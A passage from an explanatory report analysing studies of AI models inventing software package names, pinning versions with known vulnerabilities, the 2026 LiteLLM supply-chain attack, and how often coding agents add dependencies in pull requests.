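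In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article from the security company Aikido, Durnas uses the edit distances to explain how the names arose, classing 38% as blends of two real names, 13% as typing variants and 51% as pure fabrications. These percentages add up to 102%, and the number of changed characters can't show how a model arrived at a name.

### How often the same name comes back

An invented name is of little use to an attacker unless the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and did not come back at all in 39%.

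The 43% may be too high for ordinary chats. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and most chat models run at 0.7 to 1. In their main tests, the researchers generated code at 0.7 but asked for lists of packages at 0.01, where a model gives almost the same answer every time. If the reruns used the same settings, lists based directly on the original question would have hardly varied, while lists based on freshly generated code could have varied a lot. That could also explain why so many names came back either always or never.

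An earlier test found less repetition. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a March 2024 post for the company Lasso Security, Lanyado describes asking four models 20 such questions 100 times each. The post reports "repetitiveness" of 14% to 24% but doesn't define the measure precisely.

Different models mostly invented different package names in 2024. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models.

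### Five models in 2026

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The figures below come from version 4 of the paper, published in November 2026. A mention is one appearance of a package name in an import statement or install command.

| Model | Invented, share of mentions | Answers with an invented name | Share of Python mentions | Share of JavaScript mentions |
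|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The second column is closer to what a user would notice. Its rates are lower than the first column's partly because many answers contain no third-party package. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mentions but the lowest by answers because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Excluding those prompts, an invented name would appear in about 3.1% of its answers, the third-highest rate of the five models.

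Invented package names are much more common in Python answers (3.9% to 5.9%) than in JavaScript answers (0.6% to 1.1%), a reversal from 2024, when JavaScript had the higher rate. Churilov suggests that Python's mix of naming styles gives models more ways to get a name wrong. The counting method could also explain part of the gap. Churilov's table of Python import names that differ from the package name covers only about 1,157 cases, so a correct but rare import name would still count as invented.

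All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a fairly short list of names. Some can't be registered, however, because four of the npm names are in a scope that belongs to the makers of Ember, a JavaScript framework, and PyPI blocks some names outright. When PyPI's security team and the company Socket reviewed an earlier, longer list, they judged 53 names registrable. The PyPI part of the list has changed since then, so the number for the current list is not known.

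Churilov suggests that models from different companies make the same mistake because they learn from similar public text, where people often use informal package names, and because they may extend naming conventions too far. The shared prompts could be a third reason. Llama 2 wrote half of them, and one published example refers to Flask-Limiter, a package that limits how often people can use a web service, by a shortened name. If other prompts contain wrong names, all five models may have copied them. Searching the prompts for the 104 names would show how often this happened.

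### Whether models have improved since 2024

The 2026 rates look similar to those of the commercial models in 2024, and Churilov concludes that the best models are at about the same level. But Spracklen and colleagues asked for lists of packages and got about four names per Python question from GPT-4 Turbo. Churilov took the names from the code and got roughly one per Python answer from Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking for a list might lead a model to include less reliable names, so it's unclear whether commercial models have improved, got worse or stayed the same.

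The drop for open models is probably too large for the method to explain. DeepSeek V3.2's rate is 4.8%, while open models averaged 21.7% in 2024. But DeepSeek V3.2 is very large, and most of the earlier models were small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Small models still often suggest packages that don't exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% in Python across eight models, including some with under two billion parameters.

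In the same study, counting modules from Python's standard library as invented packages would have raised the average to 32.3%. Churilov checked for this error and found no standard-library modules among the candidates.

### Why the older 2026 figures were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and counted 127 names that all five models had invented. Version 4 replaces these figures, and its rates are about a fifth lower for every model. People still quote the old figures. For example, OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security, gives the old range in its listing for an October talk.

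The earlier versions compared names with fixed lists from 2025, so packages published between then and April 2026 looked invented. They also treated correct import names as wrong package names. For version 4, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries on two days in November 2026, using two methods for each registry. If a package existed, its creation date showed whether it predated the model's suggestion.

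For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that dropped out, 189 were correct import names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The remaining 12 were uncertain cases and a spelling variant.

The stored data contained 139 shared names, not the 127 in the earlier paper. Version 4 removed 35 of them, 26 of which came only from correct import statements.

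### What the new rates leave out

The models answered each prompt once, without searching the web or running commands. A coding agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist sees the error and can look for the right name, so these rates don't show how often agents end up with a bad package. They also don't cover smaller models or other languages. The main studies cover only Python and JavaScript, though *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends the research to Rust.

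Some of the remaining errors would make the true rates higher than the measured ones. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, perhaps with suitable answers. Churilov also counted only the first package in each `pip install` command and skipped requirements files and newer package managers. The incomplete table of import names would make the true rates lower.

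The choice of prompts matters more than any of this. For Stack Overflow questions, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were invented, depending on how recent the questions were, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% for prompts written by Llama 2. Churilov regards the Stack Overflow rates as lower bounds for real use, arguing that prompts written by a model stray further from familiar questions. But the Llama 2 prompts describe particular packages, which pushes a model to find a package for the job. Many real requests need only common packages or none, so the rate in real use could as easily be lower.

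### How the wording of a request matters

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, with 300 Python requests. Their system checked the package names in each answer and gave the model one retry if any looked suspicious. The results below count requests whose answers still had a suspicious name after the retry.

The model failed on none of the 20 data engineering requests and on one of the 20 about security and server administration. It failed 40% to 73% of the time on prompts designed to draw out invented package names. Some of these prompts were requests for something like "the newest and most capable library" for a task. A user might naturally write that, and the newest libraries are the least likely to be in a model's training data.

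Ten prompts told the model to use a package that doesn't exist. It suggested that exact name once, a similar name three times, and real packages the other six times. So the model didn't simply accept whatever name it was given, though ten prompts is a small sample.

These percentages are specific to one small model from 2024, and the routine requests and the baits differed in topic as well as wording. Giving a model the same tasks with and without the word "newest" could isolate the effect of wording. The older data provide some support for the general pattern. For all 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in Python, the rate was higher for questions and packages that had become popular in the past year, by about 10% on average.

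Raj and Sahu also report that half of the names their system flagged already existed on PyPI, and they describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. That description is doubtful, because at least 54 of the 90 flags in that half were for names such as `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`, which are the correct import names of real packages (ignoring capital letters). Their system read names from import statements as well as install commands, and it allowed for import names only when PyPI had no package under that name. The model may therefore have written correct code in many of these cases. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they didn't inspect every package.

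### How many invented names people have registered

Churilov's November check is the best evidence on whether anyone registers the package names that models invent. About six months later, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%). One of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so more of them could be malicious.

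The list of shared names was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. During that time, people registered one of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of the 2,178 other names, about 1% of each group. The test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

It is also unclear how many of the 25 registrations had anything to do with language models. npm has about 4.2 million packages and PyPI 857,000, and developers keep publishing more under short, sensible names. Some of those will match a name a model has invented. Tracking equally plausible names that no model had suggested would give a baseline.

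At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously been used for malware. Thirteen are on npm, which replaced the malware with harmless placeholders. These don't count as hallucinations because the names were in use when the models suggested them. An attacker also can't simply register them again. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. Churilov's data don't show why the attackers picked these names. Some may have been ordinary typosquatting.

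Reports of attacks in progress have the same difficulty, because a plausible package name doesn't prove that a model ever suggested it. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, describes a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, with names that resembled those AI models invent. Durnas is more careful about `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package whose name is a shortened form of eslint-plugin-unused-imports. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, but Durnas writes that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended. People could also have shortened the name themselves.

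### What downloads show

The best-known demonstration involves `huggingface-cli`, a tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Users had to install it with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, but Lanyado noticed that models often suggested `pip install huggingface-cli` and uploaded an empty package named `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners.

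In three months, the empty package had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a newsletter article, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 for about the same period. The wrong command also appeared in the instructions for a research project from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

This test shows that an attacker could have used a package under that name to spread malware to many machines. It doesn't show that models caused the downloads. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes them to "the AI's bad advice", but a person who knew the command `huggingface-cli` could easily have guessed that the package had the same name. Comparing the downloads with those of the nonsense package helps to estimate scanner traffic, but it doesn't show how many people followed a model and how many guessed the name or copied the command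 from a website. The number of downloads can also exceed the number of users, because a company that rebuilds its software every hour can download the same package 24 times a day.

There is better evidence that a model invented the name react-codeshift, but very little sign of use. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen found the name in 237 GitHub projects, in commands that would download and run the package from npm. No such package existed. The name seems to combine those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced every copy to an October 2025 change that added 47 sets of model-written instructions for coding agents to one project. Most of the 237 projects were direct copies of that project, so the count reflects a single mistake that spread.

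Eriksen, who works for Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four a day for the next five days. Downloads of other unused names that Eriksen had registered dropped to zero after the first day, so Eriksen attributes this package's later downloads to coding agents following the instructions. That may be right, but the numbers are tiny and don't show who or what downloaded the package. People could have run the commands themselves, or security tools could have found the name by searching GitHub, as Eriksen's own research did. Those tools would have had no reason to find the other names.

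Official documentation can also give commands for packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, and getting an error because nobody had published the package it named. If an attacker had registered that name, npm's download count would not have shown whether people got the command from the documentation or from a model.

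## Security risks of old versions and of the newest release

Even the right package can have releases that are dangerous to install. Pinning an old version keeps security flaws that the maintainers have since fixed. An unpinned install avoids most of these flaws, but it can install a release published minutes earlier, which could be malware from someone who stole the publisher's password. Researchers have measured the risk from old versions for releases that language models name, while evidence on the risk from new releases comes mainly from individual attacks.

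### What a CVE means for a program

Each CVE describes one known flaw. Databases such as OSV match it to releases, either by listing them or by naming the release that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it. A release in that list or range is affected by the CVE, or "carries" it. The lookup uses only a package name and a version number, so the result is the same for every program that uses the release.

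A program that uses a version with a known flaw may still not be open to attack. It may never call the faulty function, or outsiders may have no way to send it the harmful input. Some flaws also depend on how the software runs. Django (2026) lists six CVEs fixed in version 6.0.2 of its Python web framework. One affects only sites that check passwords through mod_wsgi, an add-on for the Apache web server, and another affects only sites that use ASGI, one of two standard ways to connect Django to a web server.

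*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) applies a stricter test, counting a Python package as affected only if its code can reach the vulnerable function. The researchers examined compiled libraries bundled in the newest releases of popular packages and found 39 packages, with more than 47 million combined monthly downloads, whose code could reach a function with a known flaw. They confirmed each case with a small program that reached the flawed function through the package's public functions. This doesn't prove that an attacker could do harm, but it shows that the newest release of a package can contain an old flaw.

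A release with no published CVEs may still be unsafe. Django 6.0.1 came out on January 6, 2026, and six flaws in it became public with the fix on February 3. During those four weeks, a check of 6.0.1 against published CVEs would have missed all six.

### Known flaws in the versions that models name

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* checked the releases in ten models' answers to the 1,000 PinTrace questions against a February 2026 copy of OSV. When the models wrote versions in comments, between 36.70% (Qwen3-30B) and 55.70% (Kimi K2.5) of the answers included at least one release with a known vulnerability. Of these releases, 62.75% to 74.51% were rated high or critical severity. Between 72.27% and 91.37% of the CVEs were public before the model's knowledge cutoff.

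The first range would probably be lower for ordinary requests, since PinTrace leaves out packages with a clean history. It also has relatively few questions about pandas and NumPy, while the affected releases that came up most often belong to web packages such as requests, Django and Flask. But the researchers checked only the packages named in an answer, and counting flaws in transitive dependencies would raise the rate.

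Many of the affected releases would not have installed on the researchers' machines. Between 7.6% and 26.3% of answers both included an affected release and passed the installation and type check on Python 3.12. For MiniMax M2.5, 52.1% of answers included an affected release, but 7.6% also passed the check. The share of answers that would run and expose users to a known flaw probably lies between the two figures, because the type check rejects some working code and old releases install more easily on older versions of Python.

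The severity ratings may be high simply because models name releases old enough to have collected several flaws. The paper concludes instead that models favour releases with especially severe flaws, since only 28.90% of the records for Python packages in OSV as a whole are high or critical. But this compares a share of releases with a share of flaws, and one release can have several flaws. If the paper rates each release by its worst flaw, as seems likely, and flaws vary in severity independently, a release with three typical flaws would have a 64% chance of being rated high or critical, and one with four would have a 74% chance. Version 41.0.3 of the package cryptography, the paper's opening example, has seven flaws.

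The paper calls the exposure avoidable because most of the CVEs were public before the models' cutoffs. Six of the ten cutoffs come from prompting the models, which makes the percentages uncertain. Qwen3.5-397B has the highest percentage, 91.37%, but its cutoff, obtained this way, is January 2026, a month before the date of the OSV copy, so nearly any CVE in that copy would have been public by then.

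A public CVE also helps a model only if it can match the CVE to a version number, and the models seem to be bad at this. When the researchers told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs, the share of answers with an affected release fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose by 4.3 points.

PinTrace has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would have chosen better. *PyPitfall* (Mahon and Hou, 2025) examined the declared dependencies of 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that 4,655 (1.2%) require a release with a known vulnerability and 141,044 (37%) permit one. The 37% looks close to PinTrace's rates but measures something much weaker, since a range such as `requests>=2.0` permits many old releases while pip normally installs the newest.

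### Releases that the models never wrote

When a model gave no version, PinTrace assumed the newest release and included its security flaws in the count. This almost certainly explains why Django 6.0.1 tops the list of affected releases, since it came out after the listed cutoff dates of nine of the ten models.

Its 400 uses make up 4% of all affected uses if the total is the sum of the paper's table (9,156), or 6% if it is the figure in the paper's text (6,378). Flask 3.1.2, also near the top of the list, raises the same suspicion. It came out in August 2025, after the listed cutoffs of eight models.

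The study also counted a known flaw that a fresh install would not normally have had at the time. Django 6.0.1 was the newest release only until February 3, when the project published 6.0.2 and the six CVEs together. The study treated 6.0.1 as both the newest release and affected, so its list of releases must come from before that update and its copy of OSV from after it. Someone who ran `pip install django` on February 2 would have received a release with none of those CVEs on record, and someone who ran it on February 4 would have received the fixed one.

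The effect is largest for the requirements.txt files, where models left out most of the versions. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 6.45% of its 2,728 library uses, or about 176. The paper counts 427 affected uses in those files, so even if every version GPT-5.4 wrote was affected, at least 251 came from the researchers' rule. The paper also reports an affected release in 281 answers (28.1%), and the written versions can account for at most 176 of them.

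The comparison between the two prompts is therefore mostly one between remembered versions and the newest releases:

| Model | Version given, comments | Answers with an affected release, comments | Version given, files | Answers with an affected release, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 46.2% | 6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 50.7% | 8% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72% | 55.7% | 46% | 35.6% |
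| Llama 4 Scout | 58% | 51.7% | 8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27% | 36.7% | 59% | 44.3% |

Qwen3-30B was the only model with more affected answers under the file prompt, and also the only one that gave more versions there. Its 36.7% for comments, the low end of the paper's range, is thus no sign that it picks safer releases, since the researchers supplied most of them. (Measured as a share of releases instead of answers, its two rates are practically equal, so the reversal is weak evidence.)

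The comparison is clearest for GPT-5.4, which wrote nearly all its versions in comments and hardly any in its files. About 40.5% of the releases in its comments had known flaws, compared with 22.0% in its files. The 22.0% is too high for real installs to the extent that other packages had the same date problem as Django. A bare package name therefore probably has a larger advantage over a remembered pin, in avoiding known flaws, than the paper's tables suggest.

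That advantage applies on the day of the install. A website that installed Django 6.0.1 in January keeps the six flaws until somebody upgrades it, whatever the original command was. Django released 6.0.3 on March 3 to fix two more CVEs, so a fresh install of 6.0.2 was free of known flaws in Django itself for only about a month.

### Whether a nearby release is clean

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* reports that developers using an affected release can rarely avoid the flaw by moving to a similar release. Of 1,289 different affected releases, only 63 had an alternative with no known CVEs in the same major series (releases that share the first part of the version number). For the other 95.11%, the paper concludes that developers face a move to another major version.

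The same paper also reports a search across all series for each package's newest release with no known CVEs, which found one for 91.33% of the packages. This is compatible with the 95.11% result. If 91.33% refers to the 267 packages in PinTrace, about 23 had no clean release at all. Those 23 would each have needed some 53 different affected releases to explain the 95.11%, which is implausible. For most affected releases, a clean one must therefore have existed in another series.

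Moving to a new major version is sometimes easy. The cryptography package went from version 41 to version 46 between 2023 and 2025, so a major upgrade of that package can be a routine update. Whether it breaks a program depends on which functions the program uses.

The 95.11% also makes upgrades within a series look less useful than they are:

- It counts each affected release once, even if the models named it hundreds of times. The authors of requests had fixed the known flaws in 2.31.0, the models' favourite, by version 2.32.4, which is in the same series.
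- It requires an alternative with no known CVEs. An upgrade that removes six out of seven flaws counts as no alternative.
- The date problem may have hidden some clean releases. Django published fixed versions for three major series on February 3: 4.2.28, 5.2.11 and 6.0.2. A list of releases from before that day contains none of them.

A more useful figure would come from rerunning the search with a PyPI list and an OSV copy from the same day, and weighting each release by how often the models named it. Until then, the better evidence of the limits of upgrading is the 8.67% of packages for which every release, including the newest, has a known flaw. Users of those packages have to find out whether the flaw matters or choose another package.

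### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's automated build system.

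The malware collected passwords and access keys for cloud services, databases and other machines, and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so a machine was at risk even if no program on it used LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. The download rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 a minute by FutureSearch's figures and 800 by PyPI's, so the totals seem to differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. PyPI's account is probably the most reliable, since PyPI blocked the releases.

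PyPI compared those downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40% to 50% of installs fetched the latest version. These included installs by people who typed `pip install litellm`, by automated builds that ran the same command, and by users of other packages that depend on LiteLLM. A user who followed a model's unpinned suggestion that morning would have installed the malware, but nobody has shown how many of the downloads came from such suggestions.

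Checking for known flaws would not have helped while the releases were available. OSV's entry for the attack, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), appeared at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload. At 11:00, a check like PinTrace's would have found no known malware in 1.82.8.

The number of victims is uncertain. In August, The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) reported that the security company CloudSEK had obtained a dataset built from about 434,000 files the attackers captured. CloudSEK linked it to more than 2,500 potentially exposed organizations but did not present that figure as a count of victims. Corgea (2026), another security company, cites a view that many of these organizations were probably exposed earlier, through Trivy. The dataset therefore doesn't show how much harm the two LiteLLM releases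 did.

### Which constraints would have kept it out

FutureSearch looked up every PyPI package that directly depends on LiteLLM and sorted the 2,337 it found by version constraint. The examples show which version a fresh install would normally have chosen during the attack.

| Constraint on LiteLLM | Example | Packages | Release installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `litellm` | 283 | malicious |
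| Minimum only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | malicious |
| Upper limit above the bad releases | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | malicious |
| Upper limit below them | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | older, safe |
| Exact pin to a safe release | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | 1.80.0 |

In total, 88% of the packages allowed a malicious release. The third row is the kind of range that semantic versioning recommends, but it gave no protection because the attackers numbered their malware like an ordinary bug fix.

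An exact pin to an earlier release would have kept the malware out. So would a lockfile, unless someone created or regenerated it during the attack, when it could have recorded the malicious release as the version to install. LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with its dependencies, was unaffected because its requirements.txt pins those dependencies.

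PyPI recommends lockfiles that contain checksums. It doesn't count the output of the common command `pip freeze` as a lockfile, because that command records only names and versions. Checksums matter if an attacker tampers with an old release. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen password could have added a malicious file to a years-old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days (Willison, 2026, quoting Seth Larson). Larson knew of no case in which an attacker had added files to an old release.

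An outdated version number from a model would also have given some accidental protection. Training data that ended in 2025 could not have included a release from March 2026. A pin such as `litellm==1.80.0` would have blocked newer releases of LiteLLM, though it would not have fixed the versions of LiteLLM's own dependencies.

One user's pinning doesn't protect everyone else from a malicious update, because many installs happen through other packages. He et al. simulated a coordinated approach for npm, in which 100 carefully chosen packages pin their dependencies. This cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm were changed to let packages pass their complete set of pinned dependencies on to the programs that use them.

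Besides LiteLLM, PyPI's report covers telnyx, whose malicious releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. On March 31, 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of axios, a JavaScript package with up to 100 million downloads a week. According to Cisco Talos (2026), these were versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, and they were available for about three hours. Projects on the older 0.x series were therefore also exposed if they accepted new patches. In November, Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) described another malicious npm release, published from a compromised maintainer's account.

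### Weighing the two risks

No study has measured the risks of old versions and of the newest release on the same scale. PinTrace's percentages cover releases with known flaws, but attackers may never exploit most of those flaws in a given program. Attack reports count downloads of malware that starts stealing passwords when it runs. He and colleagues regard malicious updates as rarer but arguably more worrying, because many ordinary flaws are hard to exploit.

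The risk from installing the newest release depends heavily on how often a user installs packages. By PyPI's timeline, an unpinned install of LiteLLM at a random minute in 2026 had about a 1 in 3,500 chance of happening during the attack. A build server that fetched the newest release every hour would have downloaded the malware that day. Most packages had no such attack, but a project with hundreds of unpinned dependencies runs this kind of risk with each of them. With a pin to a flawed old version, every install includes the flaw until somebody changes the version.

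The risk also depends on what the program does and what else is on the machine. Suppose a developer runs a private script once, on a laptop that holds the company's cloud passwords. A flaw in how an old Django release handles web requests hardly matters if the script never receives any, but a malicious new release could steal the passwords at once. A public website constantly receives requests from strangers, so leaving it on a Django version with published flaws gives attackers time to use them. Its operators need security fixes promptly, but they can test a new release before adding it to the lockfile, so that the website doesn't install an unknown version every time it restarts.

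## Coding agents that add and install packages themselves

A coding agent can add a package's name to the manifest, run the install command and then run the program to see whether it works. Software called a harness, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, connects the model to files and a terminal. It returns the result of each step to the model, which uses it to generate the next step.

An agent that can read a project's files and run commands has information that a chatbot often lacks. Suppose a project pins pandas 1.5.3 and a user asks for a feature that adds rows to a table. A chatbot given only the question has to guess the release. An agent can read the pin in requirements.txt, check which version of Python is on the machine, and write code that works with both. If it calls a function that the installed release doesn't have, the error message names the function and the agent can try another.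 It can also query the registry before adding a package, for example with `npm view react version`, which prints the newest release of React.

An agent can also skip all of these steps and type a version number from memory. The user may not notice, because they no longer have to copy the command from a chat.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, and that users who had to approve prompts all day stopped paying close attention. In August 2026, the company made auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without asking, the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts, and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Most of the approved commands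 were probably harmless, so the 97% rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but people who approve nearly everything are unlikely to stop many bad installs.

A reviewer may see the new line in the manifest when the agent proposes its changes, but by then the package may already have run its own code on the agent's machine. It is also unclear how reliably agents mention the packages they add. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, includes this question but has no results yet.

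### How often agents add a dependency

The main evidence comes from pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub. *AIDev* (2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Two studies of dependencies use the same subset of 33,596 pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist, 2025) covers 26,760 pull requests in four languages, counting TypeScript and JavaScript as one. In 29.5% of them, the agent added at least one library import. That figure includes standard libraries, which need no installation. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a dependency to a manifest.

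| Language | Pull requests | Import a third-party package | Add a dependency | Dependencies added | With a version constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 2,847 (38.1%) | 9 (0.1%) | 95 | 100% |
| Python | 7,190 | 1,914 (26.6%) | 200 (2.8%) | 1,237 | 82.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 324 (3.2%) | 16 (0.2%) | 203 | 100% |
| C# | 1,983 | 738 (37.2%) | 120 (6.1%) | 593 | 46.9% |
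| All | 26,760 | 5,823 (21.8%) | 345 (1.3%) | 2,128 | 75.0% |

Agents can be expected to add dependencies less often than they import packages, because an established project already has most of what it needs. In Python, almost ten pull requests had a third-party import for every one that added a dependency, which seems plausible. The ratio in TypeScript and JavaScript was 316 to one, which seems implausible, and a second study of the same collection gives good reason to doubt it.

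Twist also concludes that the new dependencies were mostly testing and development tools. That holds for C#, where test packages were added most often. But in Python, which accounts for 200 of the 345 pull requests, the most frequent additions included requests, openai, NumPy and pandas, and pytest was the only testing tool near the top.

Maintainers accepted these changes less often than other changes. They merged 65.5% of the Python pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 76.1% of all Python pull requests, and the gap in C# was about the same size. The new packages may have put reviewers off, but pull requests that add packages probably tend to be larger, which gives reviewers more to object to.

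### Why 75% and 9% are not comparable

Of the 2,128 dependencies, 75.0% had a version constraint. Twist contrasts this with the 2023 data, in which roughly 9% of ChatGPT conversations mentioned a version, and concludes that agents have much better habits. Twist concedes, however, that the figures are "not directly comparable".

The 9% and 75.0% figures measure very different things. The 9% is a share of conversations with imports, and users had supplied most of the version numbers themselves, while the 75.0% is a share of manifest entries. An agent that sets up a new project with 20 packages makes one decision about format but contributes 20 entries. The 345 pull requests added an average of six entries each.

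The file format also affects how often a version is given. Go's manifest, go.mod, requires a version for every package. In JavaScript, `npm install` automatically writes a version range to package.json. The 100% in both rows may therefore be due more to the tools than to the agents.

Leaving out both rows only lowers the overall share from 75% to 71%, since they contain few of the entries. Python is the most informative row, because a requirements.txt file with bare names is valid. Its 82.5% is well above the 31% in the PinTrace experiment, in which ten models wrote requirements.txt files without tools. But agents often edit a file in which other entries already have versions, and they can copy that style. Some Python tools, including `uv add`, also write version constraints automatically. The C# figure is hard to interpret because a .NET project can keep all its versions in one central file,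 so an entry without a version may be correct.

The 75.0% also includes minimum versions such as `requests>=2.0`, which are not pins.

### A count eleven times as high

Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, 2026) found 53,277 dependency changes by agents in the same collection. Of these, 45.0% were additions (about 24,000, compared with Twist's 2,128), 29.5% were removals and 25.5% were version changes.

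| | Twist | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests | 26,760 | 33,596 |
| Coverage | four languages | seven package ecosystems |
| Method | searched the added lines of manifests for dependencies | rebuilt each manifest before and after the change and compared them |
| Additions | 2,128 | about 24,000 |

Coverage can't explain much of this difference. To account for it, the 6,836 extra pull requests would have had to add more than three packages each, while the other 26,760 averaged 0.08. Both studies cover npm, which had 71.8% of all the changes that Singla and colleagues found, by agents and humans together. If the agents' additions followed the same pattern, about 17,000 of them were in npm, compared with the 95 that Twist found there.

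The likeliest explanation for most of the gap is how the two studies extracted dependencies. GitHub shows a change as a diff, which marks the added lines with a plus sign and includes a few unchanged lines around them. Here is an imaginary change to a package.json file:

```text
   "dependencies": {
     "express": "^4.19.2",
+    "lodash": "^4.17.21",
     "zod": "^3.23.8"
```

Twist kept only the added lines. By itself, the line for lodash looks like many other settings in package.json, and the heading that identifies it as a dependency is on an unchanged line. In a long file, the heading may not be in the diff at all. But when an agent creates a new package.json, every line is added, including the heading.

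A search that relied on the heading would therefore find new projects and miss nearly everything else. This would fit the nine TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which added more than ten packages each, including basic tools such as typescript, vite and prettier. Go's manifest also groups dependencies under a heading, and the 16 Go pull requests averaged almost 13 additions. This explanation is an inference from the published results, but anyone could test it with the study's public scripts.

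Twist checked the extraction by hand on 100 diffs per language. If additions to package.json are fairly rare, the sample would contain only a few, so the check could easily have missed the problem. The paper suggests instead that agents avoid adding packages because they struggle to install them, but that would not explain why they avoided it so much more in JavaScript than in Python.

The larger count may be too high. One package added to five manifests in the same repository may count five times. If the comparison ran separately on each commit, a package that an agent tried and then dropped would count as both an addition and a removal. Singla and colleagues also acknowledge that their parsers may have misclassified some changes. They too worked from diffs, which don't always contain the whole file.

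For TypeScript and JavaScript, the larger count is still probably more accurate. If agents had added packages there as often as in Python, about 208 pull requests would have done so, not nine. The overall 1.3% is therefore probably too low, but there is no corrected figure because Singla and colleagues report the number of changes, not the share of pull requests that add a package. Manually checking a few hundred pull requests that touch package.json would give a usable estimate.

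Another 17,000 npm additions, nearly all with the range that npm writes automatically, would also raise the overall share with a constraint from 75.0% to around 97%. The share would then be even less informative about what agents choose to do.

### Differences between agents

Combining figures from two papers shows how much these averages depend on which agents are in the collection. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) gives each agent's number of pull requests, and Singla and colleagues give each agent's share of the dependency changes. The last column is calculated from both.

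| Agent | Pull requests | Share of dependency changes | Changes per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 23.6% | 0.6 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 33.5% | 3.6 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 29.6% | 3.3 |
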